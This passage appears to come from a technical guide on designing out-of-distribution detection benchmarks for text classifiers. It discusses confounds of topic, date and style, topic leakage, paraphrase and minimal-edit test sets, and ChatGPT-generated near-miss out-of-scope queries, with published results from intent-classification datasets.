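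The Reuters series has the same design, and its results depend heavily on the choice of measure. As the number of OOD topics grew from one to eight, RoBERTa's area under the precision–recall curve improved from 79.8 to 97.4, but the share of OOD documents it wrongly accepted rose from 37% to 58%. According to the published counts, OOD documents also rose from 3% to 35% of the test set, which alone raises precision.

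The builder can vary the shift more cleanly by training the classifier once on a fixed set of topics, grouping the withheld topics by their similarity to the nearest training topic, and scoring each group separately. Any difference between the groups then comes from the OOD texts, because the ID texts and the model stay the same.

### What a shared publication leaves uncontrolled

Dates can separate sections almost completely. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026), which tracks storylines in the news, resampled part of the HuffPost archive to a constant number of articles per week. Two of the sections barely overlap in time:

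| Section | 2012–2013 | 2014 | 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | 8,797 | 1,403 | 0 |
| Politics | 0 | 3,684 | 21,959 |

If a builder trains on Politics and uses Parenting as OOD, ranking articles by year alone, with earlier ones treated as more unfamiliar, gives an AUROC of 0.99. A text detector that isn't given the year can still use the names of presidents, products and scandals, which change over time. The five-section split is less affected because its ID half includes both Politics and Travel, and most Travel articles were published early. The builder can remove the effect by drawing the same number of ID and OOD articles from each month, but for Politics and Parenting that would leave only articles from 2014.

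Length is easier to control. Misra found that average headline length differs little between sections, while the length of the short descriptions varies more. A set of headlines alone is therefore better matched in length than one that includes the descriptions, but it gives the detector less text.

Differences in authors and headline formulas have been studied less. Travel headlines may tend to be numbered lists where politics headlines report what someone said, and a columnist who writes for only one section gives it a personal voice. Misra suggests using the data to compare writing style across sections but does not make the comparison. Each record names its authors, so a builder can at least count how many write for both halves and, if there are enough, keep only records by those authors.

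Some stories also belong to two topics but have only one label. HuffPost files each article under one section, so a comedian's attack on a president may appear under Entertainment or Politics. If only one of those sections is OOD, the editor's choice of section determines whether the detector's answer is scored as correct. Someone has to read the stories to exclude these cases, because the archive records no second label.

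### Topic leakage

Overlapping topics are also a problem in authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. To check that a model relies on style and not subject, researchers test it on topics absent from training. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, point out that differently named topics can share content, which they call topic leakage. Their data are fan fiction, with about 4,000 topic labels naming the story each text is based on. Random selection put "X-Men: Evolution" in training and "X-Men: The Movie" in the test set.

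Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), selects a smaller set of topics that differ from one another:

1. Embed every text with a pre-trained sentence encoder and average the embeddings within each topic.
2. Start with the topic that has the lowest average similarity to all the others.
3. For each remaining topic, compute its similarity to every topic already selected, and multiply the mean of these values by their maximum.
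4. Add the topic with the lowest product, and repeat until the set has the desired size. Discard the other topics.

Multiplying the mean similarity by the maximum penalizes a topic that is very similar to even one topic already in the set. Suppose the set has three topics. Candidate A has a similarity of 0.80 to each, and candidate B has similarities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.60. B has the lower mean, 0.72 against 0.80, but HITS selects A because its product is lower, 0.64 against 0.68.

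Sawatphol and colleagues compared a 70-topic HITS sample with five random samples of 70 topics, training and testing five verification models on ten splits of each. One model was a deliberately poor verifier that relied on topic words.

| Measure | HITS | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of training and test topics | 0.775 | 0.841 |
| Maximum similarity | 0.862 | 0.922 |
| Overall score of the topic-word model | 0.852 | 0.874 |
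| Average rank correlation of models between splits | 0.92 | 0.86 |

A higher rank correlation means that the models finish in a more similar order whichever topics are in the test split. Correlations for the random samples ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the leading model changed from one sample to another. The gain from HITS is modest. With HITS, two of the five models finished fourth and fifth on every split, so only the order of the top three changed. The benefit also varied with the number of topics, with a correlation of 0.88 for 60 topics, 0.93 for 90 and 0.84 for 100.

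In authorship work, topic is a distraction, and leakage makes the test too easy for models that exploit it. In OOD detection, where the task is to notice a new topic, leakage puts familiar meaning in the OOD half, and a detector loses points for correctly accepting it. HITS would remove these cases, but because it selects the least similar topics, it would also enlarge the shift and remove the merely similar topics that make a near-distribution test worth running.

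Merging topics suits the purpose better than discarding them, although the one version Sawatphol and colleagues tried, assigning each unselected topic to its nearest selected one, gave a slightly lower rank correlation than discarding (0.89 against 0.92). They also suggest merging only topics above a similarity threshold, but did not test it. In an OOD benchmark, that would keep Wellness and Healthy Living on the same side of the split but still allow Wellness and Parenting to be separated. Similarity scores can be used to find candidate pairs, but someone should read a sample from each pair, because two related subjects can score above the threshold just as two names for one subject can.

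### Collecting out-of-scope queries for CLINC150

A topic split can only test topics already in the archive. To test requests that no existing class covers, a builder has to collect them. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues did this for CLINC150 in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), using the same method that had produced the supported queries.

For the supported half, paid online workers wrote questions and commands they might give an artificial assistant on a given subject. The researchers sorted these queries into 150 intents by hand. More workers then rephrased existing queries or responded to short scenarios until each intent had 150 queries.

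Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries were worker mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none. These are probably the best-matched OOD texts in the set, because their writers had the same instructions as everyone else. For the rest, Larson and colleagues gave workers the same kinds of task with new subjects, taken from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. They kept at most four queries per prompt so that no subject would dominate.

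Only about 69% of the queries from these prompts were out of scope. Workers do not know all 150 intents, so they can write a supported request even when the prompt is about a new subject. At that rate, a builder has to collect about 1,450 queries to keep 1,000, and someone who knows every intent has to read them all. Without that check, about 31% of the OOD half would be supported requests, and a detector that judged every meaning correctly would have an AUROC of about 0.85 instead of 1.

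Larson and colleagues also processed the text of both halves in the same way, putting it in lower case, removing final punctuation and replacing duplicates. However, they divided the halves into training, validation and test data differently. They put all supported queries by one worker in the same part, so that a model could not benefit from recognising a worker's phrasing. They divided the out-of-scope queries by prompt, which keeps queries on one subject together but allows a worker who wrote supported training queries to appear in the out-of-scope test set. If that happened often, some out-of-scope test queries would have a more familiar style than the supported ones, which would make the test slightly harder than intended.

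Using the same collection procedure kept the style constant better than it kept the topic constant. Larson and colleagues describe the out-of-scope queries as often similar in topic to the supported ones, but Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues found hardly any about banking or credit cards in the sample they read. Prompts produce requests about whatever they mention, so a builder who wants unfamiliar banking requests has to write prompts about banking.

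### How ROSTD differs

*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROSTD, a set of 4,590 OOD sentences written to add to a corpus that another team had already published. That corpus contains about 43,000 requests to an assistant about topics such as alarms and the weather.

The writers were English speakers from English-speaking countries. They saw five training examples of each intent, could open a menu to see more, and had to write grammatical, sensible sentences that matched none of the intents. Two people who had not written any sentences then judged whether each one was ID or OOD. Sentences were kept if both judged them OOD and discarded if both judged them ID, and a third person settled disagreements. This is a more explicit label check than Larson and colleagues describe.

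| Feature | CLINC150 | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|
| Task for OOD writers | The same kinds of task as for ID, with new subjects | Write something outside the listed intents |
| Origin of the ID text | Same project | Earlier corpus by another team |
| Control on repetition | Four queries per prompt | None reported |
| Label check | Review by people who know the intents | Two fresh judges, and a third if they disagree |

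The style match is weaker. Someone told to avoid a list of intents has a different task from someone who wants an alarm set, and may not write a request. ROSTD includes statements such as "all Star Wars movie are great", and 28% of its sentences are subjective questions, such as which colour goes with navy blue. A detector can flag such sentences because they are not commands, regardless of their topic. Gangal and colleagues also dropped OOD sentences of fewer than three words. If the ID half still contains requests like "cancel alarm", their length alone identifies them as ID.

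Gangal and colleagues argue that withheld classes are artificial and that ROSTD is the harder test. ROSTD was harder for confidence-based detection, but a plain language-model likelihood did better on it (AUROC 95) than on withheld intents from another corpus (AUROC 82). Because likelihood also responds to background, a difference in style would produce this pattern. New subjects with new vocabulary could also produce it, and the two corpora differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from style.

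### Reusing topics or collecting text

The choice between splitting an archive and collecting new text depends first on what the system will encounter. Splitting is better if the archive contains topics that resemble the expected unfamiliar texts, and if enough text remains after merging overlapping topics and matching dates and lengths. This suits a news classifier that will encounter new subjects from the same newsroom. Collecting new headlines for it would add expense and probably match the style less well.

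Collecting new text makes sense when the important unfamiliar requests fall outside every existing class, as they often do for an assistant, and when the original procedure can still be repeated. The new collection should use the same instructions, a similar pool of writers and the same clean-up, changing only the subject of the prompt. The budget should allow for discarding about a third of the collected text.

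If the original procedure is no longer available, one group of writers can produce new ID and OOD queries side by side, from prompts that differ only in the intent. The old corpus is then used for training, and the new queries make up both halves of the test. The new queries may differ in style from the training data, but this will be true of both halves, so style will give the detector much less help in telling ID from OOD queries.

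## Using paraphrases and minimal edits to separate wording from meaning

Splitting a corpus by topic, or repeating its collection procedure, makes the two halves of a test set similar in style on average. Rewriting gives closer control, because the builder starts from one text and changes either its wording or its meaning. Changing one word can turn a supported request into one the detector should flag.

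### The two-by-two design

A test text has a known or a new meaning and a familiar or an unfamiliar style. This gives four cells:

| | Familiar style | Unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|
| Known meaning | Ordinary ID text: accept | Paraphrase of an ID text: accept |
| New meaning | Minimal edit or near miss: flag | Text from an unrelated source: flag |

A detector of unfamiliar meaning and a detector of unfamiliar style give different answers only when a text is unfamiliar in one respect but not the other. A benchmark made by joining two unrelated datasets contains only texts that are familiar in both respects or unfamiliar in both. Both detectors classify these texts correctly, so the benchmark cannot tell the detectors apart.

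Research on adversarial examples, which are texts built to make a model fail, has names for the errors in the other two cells. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls an example "fickle" if a rewording that keeps the meaning changes the model's output, and "obstinate" if an edit changes the correct label but not the output. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) reports that adversarially trained models were still vulnerable to obstinate examples, so a builder should not infer success in one cell from success in the other.

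Suppose a bank's assistant supports only transfers and lost cards. The table lists twelve queries with invented unfamiliarity scores:

| Query | Meaning | Style | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer £50 to my savings account | Known | Usual | 8 |
| Move £200 to my joint account | Known | Usual | 12 |
| Send £30 to Maria Jones | Known | Usual | 15 |
| I have lost my debit card | Known | Usual | 19 |
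| My card is missing, please cancel it | Known | Usual | 22 |
| can u ping fifty quid over to my savings | Known | Slang | 81 |
| What is my account balance? | New | Usual | 14 |
| yo how much dosh have i got left | New | Slang | 70 |
| wots the interest on ur savings thing | New | Slang | 77 |
| gonna need a new pin, forgot mine lol | New | Slang | 84 |
| can i get a bigger overdraft or nah | New | Slang | 88 |
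| fancy opening a kids account, how tho | New | Slang | 93 |

The OOD query scores higher than the ID query in 30 of the 36 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.83. But 25 of those 30 pairs compare an ID query in the usual style with an OOD query in slang. Among the ten pairs that share a style, the detector ranks five correctly, which is chance. It ranks the one remaining pair incorrectly, scoring the ID transfer request in slang 81 and the plainly worded OOD balance request 14.

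With three queries in each cell, a detector that responded only to style would have an expected AUROC of 0.5. Balancing the cells helps less when a detector responds to both style and meaning, so it is better to report a separate AUROC for each pairing of an ID cell with an OOD cell. The most informative pairing compares reworded ID texts with minimally edited OOD texts, because ranking them by style gives the opposite order to ranking them by meaning. On this pairing, a perfect detector of meaning has an AUROC of 1 and a pure detector of style has an AUROC of 0.

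### Equivalent intents from other datasets

The easiest way to find known meanings in an unfamiliar style is to use another dataset with the same labels. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, went through six intent datasets by hand and found 16 groups of equivalent intents. They use "covariate shift" for what amounts to a background shift. In the group for setting alarms, for example, one dataset has "set an alarm for two hours from now please" and another has "wake me up after 2 hours".

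They built two benchmarks from these groups. CLINC14-COV has 1,400 training queries from CLINC, covering 14 intents. Its ordinary test has 420 more CLINC queries with those intents, and its shifted test has 420 queries with equivalent intents from the other datasets. HWU12-COV has the same design, with 12 intents and training data from HWU64 and MASSIVE, two other collections of assistant requests. All four tests use the same 1,000 out-of-scope queries from CLINC.

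The table gives results for a Mahalanobis detector built on a fine-tuned BERT, an older model similar to RoBERTa. Accuracy counts both supported queries that are classified correctly and out-of-scope queries that are flagged.

| Test | Source of supported queries | Source of out-of-scope queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC14-COV, ordinary | Same as training | Same as training | 95.2% |
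| CLINC14-COV, shifted | New | Same as training | 86.9% |
| HWU12-COV, ordinary | Same as training | New | 91.1% |
| HWU12-COV, shifted | New | New | 86.5% |

The 8.3-point drop on CLINC14-COV must come entirely from the supported queries, since the out-of-scope queries are the same in both tests. The drop amounts to about 118 of the 1,420 test queries, so accuracy on the 420 supported ones fell by about 28 points. By the same calculation, accuracy on supported queries fell by about 24 points for maximum softmax probability and 42 for DCLOOS, which trains on synthetic OOD text and had been the most accurate method on the ordinary test.

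On HWU12-COV, the Mahalanobis detector lost only about nine points on supported queries. The sources of the test queries may explain part of the difference. In the shifted CLINC14-COV test, the supported queries come from new sources and the out-of-scope ones from the training source, so a detector that responds to style tends to misjudge both. In the shifted HWU12-COV test, both kinds of query come from new sources. The HWU12-COV classifier also had about four times as many training examples per intent, drawn from two corpora, which could have made it more robust.

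Most of the drop in performance seems to come from false alarms, where the classifier rejects supported queries as out of scope. In one CLINC14-COV run, it mislabelled only two of the shifted queries about dates when it had to choose a supported intent, but 24 when it could also answer "out of scope". Khosla and Gangadharaiah attribute this to the classifier's lower confidence on the shifted queries, which pushed their scores past the detection threshold.

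Borrowed queries reflect real variation, but the builder does not choose what varies. Length, capitalisation and typical subject matter may all change at once. Deciding which intents are equivalent also takes judgement. One study matches HWU64's intent for takeaway orders with a CLINC intent called "order", which sounds broader. If a borrowed query falls outside the intent as the training data define it, flagging it is correct, but the benchmark counts the flag as an error.

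### Writing controlled paraphrases

Paraphrasing lets the builder choose which aspects of style to change. But most edits to a sentence change its meaning, as *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) points out. A paraphrase set therefore needs a filter to remove paraphrases that change the meaning, and someone has to check that the filter works.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, describe one of the more careful procedures. They wanted to know whether language models answer equivalent questions consistently, but a builder could use the same steps to reword ID queries:

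1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites each question. The prompt includes either a structural hint, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual.
2. A word-overlap filter removes any version that shares 80% or more of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two versions have the same meaning and make the same assumptions.
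4. A separate model checks that each version logically implies the other, which should catch added or missing conditions.

Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from a set of factual questions but only 92.4% of those from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A rewrite is probably more likely to change a condition in a word problem.

Even a few bad paraphrases can distort the results for strong models. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues measured how often the verdict on a model's answer to the original question (correct or incorrect) differed from the majority verdict across the paraphrases. When they also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while the rate for the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. So about half of GPT-4.1-mini's apparent inconsistency may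 have come from faulty paraphrases. Faulty paraphrases would also make a good OOD detector look inconsistent, because it is right to flag a paraphrase that no longer matches any supported intent.

Automatic judges also make mistakes that a reader would catch. Tran (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to compare original texts with versions reworded by *perturber*, a tool that applies 68 kinds of rewording. The model accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". It was still useful on average, with a same-meaning rate of 0.67 for rewordings intended to keep the meaning and 0.15 for a control group that changed the content. Tran pairs the judge with edit distance, which measures how many characters changed, because a judge can approve a paraphrase that barely differs from the original. Embedding similarity is less useful as a second check because it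 correlates with the judge's verdict (0.57).

Some drift in meaning can be prevented. For *QO-Bench* (2026), a test of document search, GPT-5.5 had to change the sentence structure of each question but copy every date, name and stock symbol exactly. A program checked the copying and a person screened the results. For banking queries, the protected items would be amounts, payees, dates and any negation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) more simply tells the model to avoid negations. Neither measure stops errors in ordinary words. For example, in *Say It Another Way* (2025), a model changed "the family with young kids" to "the family alongside young kids".

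Hand-written sets are small but easier to verify. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which score whether a chatbot's reply is safe. As well as generating paraphrases automatically, they wrote one set of refusals and one of agreements by hand, each with 15 to 18 versions. Even so, whether two sentences have the same meaning can be debatable. In their opening example, a guard model gives "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, but only the second sentence implies that the conversation is unsafe.

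Their results also show why the choice of styles matters. For replies that the larger Granite Guardian model had confidently scored as safe, ordinary paraphrases reversed the verdict in 0.06% of cases. Rewriting the replies in styles such as legalese and pirate talk raised the rate to 18.9%. Training the model to give paraphrases consistent scores raised the rate for those styles to 26.9%. A builder should therefore include styles that the detector's training did not cover, preferably ones that customers might use.

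These percentages count an original as reversed if at least one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so they depend on how many paraphrases it has. If a detector had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each paraphrase, it would flag at least one in about 15% of sets of eight and 30% of sets of 18. The share of individual paraphrases flagged doesn't tend to rise with the number of paraphrases.

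### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

Minimal edits, unlike paraphrases, keep the style and change the meaning. The best-known set comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid online workers to turn positive IMDb film reviews into negative ones, or negative ones into positive ones. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives or raised a rating from three stars to eight, and others put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers read all the results and rejected about 2%, because the verdict had not changed or the text was spam.

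Arora and colleagues used ordinary IMDb reviews as ID and the edited reviews as OOD. Perplexity had an AUROC of 53.5 (on a 0–100 scale), and maximum softmax probability had 63.7. Their word-count classifier, which learns from both sets, reached 77.5. Perplexity's low score is unsurprising, since most of each edited review is unchanged.

However, a detector probably should not flag these reviews. A sentiment classifier is trained on both positive and negative reviews, so a positive review rewritten as a negative one still belongs to a class in the training data. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 19,000 original reviews, it correctly classified 93.2% of the originals and 88.3% of the edited ones. A detector that rejected the edited reviews would therefore mostly reject texts that the classifier labels correctly.

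Arora and colleagues count the edits as a semantic shift because they change the distribution of features that correlate with the label. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,700 originals did fall from 80.0% on originals to 51.0% on edited reviews, but it relied partly on words like "romantic" and "horror", which correlate with good and bad verdicts in the data without determining them. The edits broke this link between background and label without introducing a new meaning. The 63.7 therefore mostly reflects how often the classifier is less confident about unusual combinations, such as a horror film that the reviewer loved. The edited reviews are a useful test of robustness, but they belong in the ID half.

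Minimal edits produce OOD texts when the new meaning matches none of the supported labels. For instance, "I have lost my card" can be edited to "I have found my card", which the assistant in the example doesn't support. A builder could also train a detector on positive reviews alone and treat negative ones as OOD.

Combining the two film-review studies creates further problems. Kaushik and colleagues took their reviews from IMDb's training data, after dropping the longest 20%. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their models on that training data and used IMDb's test data as ID. Each OOD review is therefore a near copy of a review used in training, which makes it look more familiar than it should. The OOD half also lacks the longest reviews, which the word-count classifier could exploit.

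A builder can avoid both problems by editing only test texts and comparing each edited text with its original. The natural measure is the share of pairs in which the edited version scores as more unfamiliar. The subject, the author and most of the words are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the result.

Edited texts may still be recognizable as edited. BERT distinguished original reviews from edited ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When workers made a review positive, they most often inserted "great", "good" and "best". *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) notes that workers who rely on simple patterns change only a few of the features that determine the label. A test made this way covers a narrow range of new meanings. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues respond by generating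 looser edits with more varied language. These edits helped as training data, but in a matched test each additional change could also shift the style. Asking several people to edit the same text adds variety with less risk of this. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the positions changed by either worker were changed by both.

### Negated and implied intents

Negation can take a request out of its intent in a word or two. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, used it to test the embeddings that intent classifiers and distance-based detectors depend on. Each test item is a triplet, such as:

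- Original: "I want to order a pizza"
- Negation: "I don't want to order pizza"
- Implicature, which hints at the intent without stating it: "I am really hungry"

A good intent embedding should place the original closer to the implicature, which expresses the same intent in new words, than to the negation, which keeps the words but not the intent.

The original queries came from the test data of BANKING77, HWU64 and CLINC150. GPT-4 did not reliably negate them when asked directly. For example, it turned a question about restrictions on carry-on bags into "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which has the same intent. The researchers therefore wrote several negated versions of each intent by hand and had GPT-4 modify the query to fit one of them. For the implicatures, GPT-3.5 proposed ten situations for each intent, and GPT-4 wrote three queries per situation.

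Eight people checked a sample, with three judging each query. By majority vote, 52 of 59 implicatures conveyed the target intent, but so did nine of the 59 negations. If the full set is similar, about 15% of the supposedly OOD queries are mislabelled. A negation can also match a different supported intent. For example, "I don't want that transfer any more" could belong under cancelling a payment.

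The four embedding models placed the original closer to the implicature in only 2.0% to 3.9% of triplets, compared with 50% for random guessing. When another query with the same intent replaced the implicature, the figure was still only 19% to 24%. Mislabelled items can't account for results this low. The embeddings mostly reflected shared words, just as the invented detector in the banking example reflected style.

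These results don't directly predict detector scores, because a distance-based detector compares a query with all the training texts. "I am really hungry" may lie far from one pizza order and close to another training query. The embeddings also hold some information about negation. The best of the four models correctly matched 87.4% of negated queries to the name of the negated intent rather than the name of the original intent.

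A set of negations has an obvious cue, because nearly every OOD query contains "not", "don't" or something similar. Adding ID queries with a negation that doesn't change the intent, such as "I don't want to wait, please transfer £50 now", fixes this.

Repetition within a text can also distort results. Arora and colleagues tested detectors on sentence pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first except for an antonym. Perplexity had an AUROC of 4.5 out of 100, far below chance, because language models give high probability to text that repeats itself, and this outweighed any effect of the changed meaning. A builder who edits one sentence of a pair should therefore check that the in-distribution pairs are similarly repetitive.

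### Questions with the needed context removed

Removing a question's context can also make it unanswerable without changing the question itself. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* to test whether language models decline to answer when they should. From three sets of maths and science questions, GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU, they selected items that give information before the final question, then made a second version of each by deleting everything before that question. They also removed all patient details from MediQ, a medical set.

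Whether such questions are OOD depends on the system. A solver meant only for complete problems should flag them, and Arora and colleagues give unanswerable questions as an example of semantic shift. The pairs are well matched in source and subject, but deletion shortens the text, so a detector could separate complete from incomplete problems well by length alone. Consider this invented problem: "A baker makes 12 loaves a day and sells each for $3. How much does she earn in a week?" Deleting the first sentence cuts it from 20 words to eight and leaves "she" referring to no one.

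Replacing the context avoids this. "A baker makes 12 kinds of loaf and works 3 miles away" has as many words as the original first sentence and the same two numbers, but the question can no longer be answered. Replacement takes more work than automatic deletion because someone has to confirm that the new text doesn't supply the answer in another way.

Deletion doesn't always make a question unanswerable either. Kirichenko and colleagues considered including a modified version of Natural Questions, a set of web searches, but left it out after finding that many of the questions could be answered without their context. A builder can screen for this by giving the shortened questions to a strong model and removing those it answers correctly.

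The 20 models in the study, including GPT-4o and o1, often answered anyway, and on MediQ they almost never declined. These results measure what a model writes, which can differ from what a detector could find in its internal state. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. A detector that uses a model's embeddings might therefore flag unanswerable questions that the model answers.

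### Rewriting both halves with one model

When the ID and OOD halves already exist and may differ in style, the builder can have one language model rewrite both with the same prompt. This removes many differences in spelling, punctuation and tone. If a detector's AUROC drops after the rewrite, style probably contributed to the original score, provided the rewrite kept the meaning. Rewriting only the OOD half would add the model's typical wording as a new cue. Near misses that a model writes from scratch have the same problem.

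The proviso needs its own test. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how language models decide consumer complaints, includes a suitable one. GPT-4o-mini rewrote complaints in a plain, neutral style so that the writer's manner would not affect the decision. It also rewrote versions of 200 complaints with the facts deliberately strengthened or weakened. The measure of success is

retention = (strengthened − weakened, after rewriting) / (strengthened − weakened, before rewriting)

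where each term is the average decision. A value near 1 means that the facts still affect the decision as much as before, and a value near 0 means that the rewrite has erased the difference. For an OOD benchmark, the equivalent is to rewrite minimal pairs such as the lost and found cards and check that people can still tell them apart. The risk is probably greatest for near-distribution texts, because a model may smooth an unusual request into a common one.

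Rewriting cannot equalise what texts include or the order in which they present it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written an answer. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and its accuracy was still 91.4% after GPT-4o mini had paraphrased every answer. Summarising the answers lowered accuracy to 58.1%, but a summary also discards details that may determine whether a text is OOD. Short banking queries give a classifier much less information than chatbot answers do, so rewriting may equalise them better.

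The rewritten texts will also differ from the training data. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that after language models rewrote texts, trained classifiers predicted that the writers were older, more agreeable and less extraverted. Rewriting affects both halves, so AUROC may change little, but a threshold set on unrewritten ID text could produce many false alarms. The builder can reset the threshold on rewritten ID text or rewrite the training data too.

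A style classifier trained on the two halves to check the result may learn to distinguish their subjects instead of their styles. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained style classifiers on Bible translations and varied how much of the content appeared in more than one style. Classifiers trained with little overlap did worse when content no longer predicted style. The classifier used for this check should therefore learn from paraphrase pairs, where each message appears in both styles. If it still separates the rewritten halves, some difference in style probably remains.

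## Generating near misses with a language model

A language model can write thousands of out-of-scope queries cheaply, without a source text for each one. But the builder gives up some control, because the model may determine each query's topic and it writes in its own style.

### The keyword pipeline

Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, built near misses around the words that a classifier probably relies on. In their opening example, an assistant for personal finance mistakes "How do I balance on the river bank?" for a request for an account balance. They used GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023, on five public intent datasets:

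1. For each intent, find the five most frequent words in the training queries, leaving out common function words and anything under three characters.
2. Pick two of the five.
3. Show the model the intent's name and five of its queries.
4. Tell the model to write a question of fewer than 15 tokens that contains both words and is unrelated to the intent. Collect four questions this way.
5. Ask the model whether each question belongs to the intent after all, and discard those that do.
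6. Give the model the names of all the intents in the dataset, and discard any question that matches one.
7. Read what is left by hand, and discard any question whose label the reviewers cannot agree on.

CLINC150's translation intent contains queries like "How do I say hello in french", so its keywords include "hello" and "say". The model used this pair to write "Should I say hello to my neighbors every morning", which passed both checks and stayed in the set. Despite the instruction, it also wrote a translation request, "How to say the spanish word for hello", which the checks removed.

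Li and colleagues used two keywords because with one, the questions resembled the supported queries less, and with three or more, GPT-3.5 often left a word out or wrote a supported request. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so a current model could probably handle more. Li and colleagues also requested one question at a time, because questions written in a batch shared most of their words.

### What the filters removed

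Five keywords make ten pairs, so four questions per pair come to 40 per intent.

| Dataset | Generated | Passed own-intent check | Passed all-intents check | Kept after review | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 6,000 | 4,442 | 2,278 | 2,266 | 38% |
| BANKING77 | 1,440 | 1,169 | 742 | 734 | 51% |
| ATIS (air travel) | 640 | 458 | 226 | 220 | 34% |
| Snips (voice assistant) | 280 | 200 | 95 | 90 | 32% |
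| HWU64 | 2,720 | 1,903 | 438 | 422 | 16% |
| All | 11,080 | 8,172 | 3,779 | 3,732 | 34% |

At 40 per intent, the 1,440 questions for BANKING77 would cover only 36 of its 77 intents, so the set may not represent the whole corpus.

The own-intent check passed 81% of the BANKING77 questions and 70% of the HWU64 ones. Most of the difference in yield comes from the next check, which passed 63% of the remaining BANKING77 questions but only 23% of the remaining HWU64 ones, probably because HWU64's intents are broader. A question about neighbours or pets is clearly outside a bank's intents, but HWU64's intents are for a general assistant, and two of them, for odd remarks and factual questions, cover almost any subject. Li and colleagues left those two out of training and testing for this reason. If the list they gave the model for checking still included them, the model would have rejected most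 general questions.

Filtering this heavily may remove a larger share of the good near misses, which sound related to a supported intent. In the all-intents check, the model had only the intents' names to go by. Suppose 100 valid near misses include 50 that are close to a supported intent and 50 that are remote from all of them. If the check wrongly rejects 40% of the close ones and 5% of the remote ones, the close ones fall from 50% of the set to 39%. Li and colleagues accept the loss of some valid questions because they wanted to collect questions that are certainly out of scope. That is reasonable for label accuracy, but it can make the test easier, and reviewers who read only the accepted questions will not notice. A builder should also read a random sample of the rejected questions and put the valid ones back.

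The losses may also be uneven across intents. HWU64 kept about six questions per intent on average, and some intents may have kept none.

The hand review removed 47 questions, or 1.2% of those that had passed both checks. Sixteen of them came from HWU64, where the removal rate was 3.7%.

### Scores on general and generated queries

Li and colleagues trained BERT only on supported queries and used maximum softmax probability as the score. For comparison, they used CLINC's human-written out-of-scope queries (the "general" ones), after removing any that matched an intent in the other datasets. The last two columns give FPR95, here the share of out-of-scope queries that the detector wrongly accepted.

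| Dataset | AUROC, general | AUROC, generated | Accepted, general | Accepted, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.968 | 0.914 | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| BANKING77 | 0.964 | 0.810 | 20.5% | 63.9% |
| ATIS | 0.964 | 0.953 | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| Snips | 0.956 | 0.864 | 22.3% | 40.0% |
| HWU64 | 0.921 | 0.917 | 39.2% | 46.2% |

The generated queries were harder than the general ones on every dataset, but the difference in AUROC was 0.154 on BANKING77 and only 0.004 on HWU64. Heavy filtering could explain the small difference on HWU64 if it removed the closest near misses. But the general queries were also harder on HWU64 than on any other dataset, which left less room for a gap. To test the filtering explanation, one could tighten the checks on BANKING77 until only 16% of its questions remained and see whether the AUROC rose.

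The BANKING77 gap can't be attributed to meaning alone either, because the general queries again come from CLINC and the generated ones from a language model.

### Shared words and shared domain

One near miss for CLINC's phone-finding intent is "how do i find and locate a lost pet", which shares "find" and "locate" with the supported queries but is about animals instead of devices. The model generated "can temperature change the color of a blue flame" for the intent that changes the colour of smart lights, and "how do i make a homemade washing machine" for the one that makes coffee. Of the 13 examples Li and colleagues print, perhaps the most plausible as a request to the same assistant is "can i book a reservation for the flight", generated for the restaurant-booking intent. When a model has to use an intent's words but avoid its subject, it tends to move to a remote topic or another sense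 of a word.

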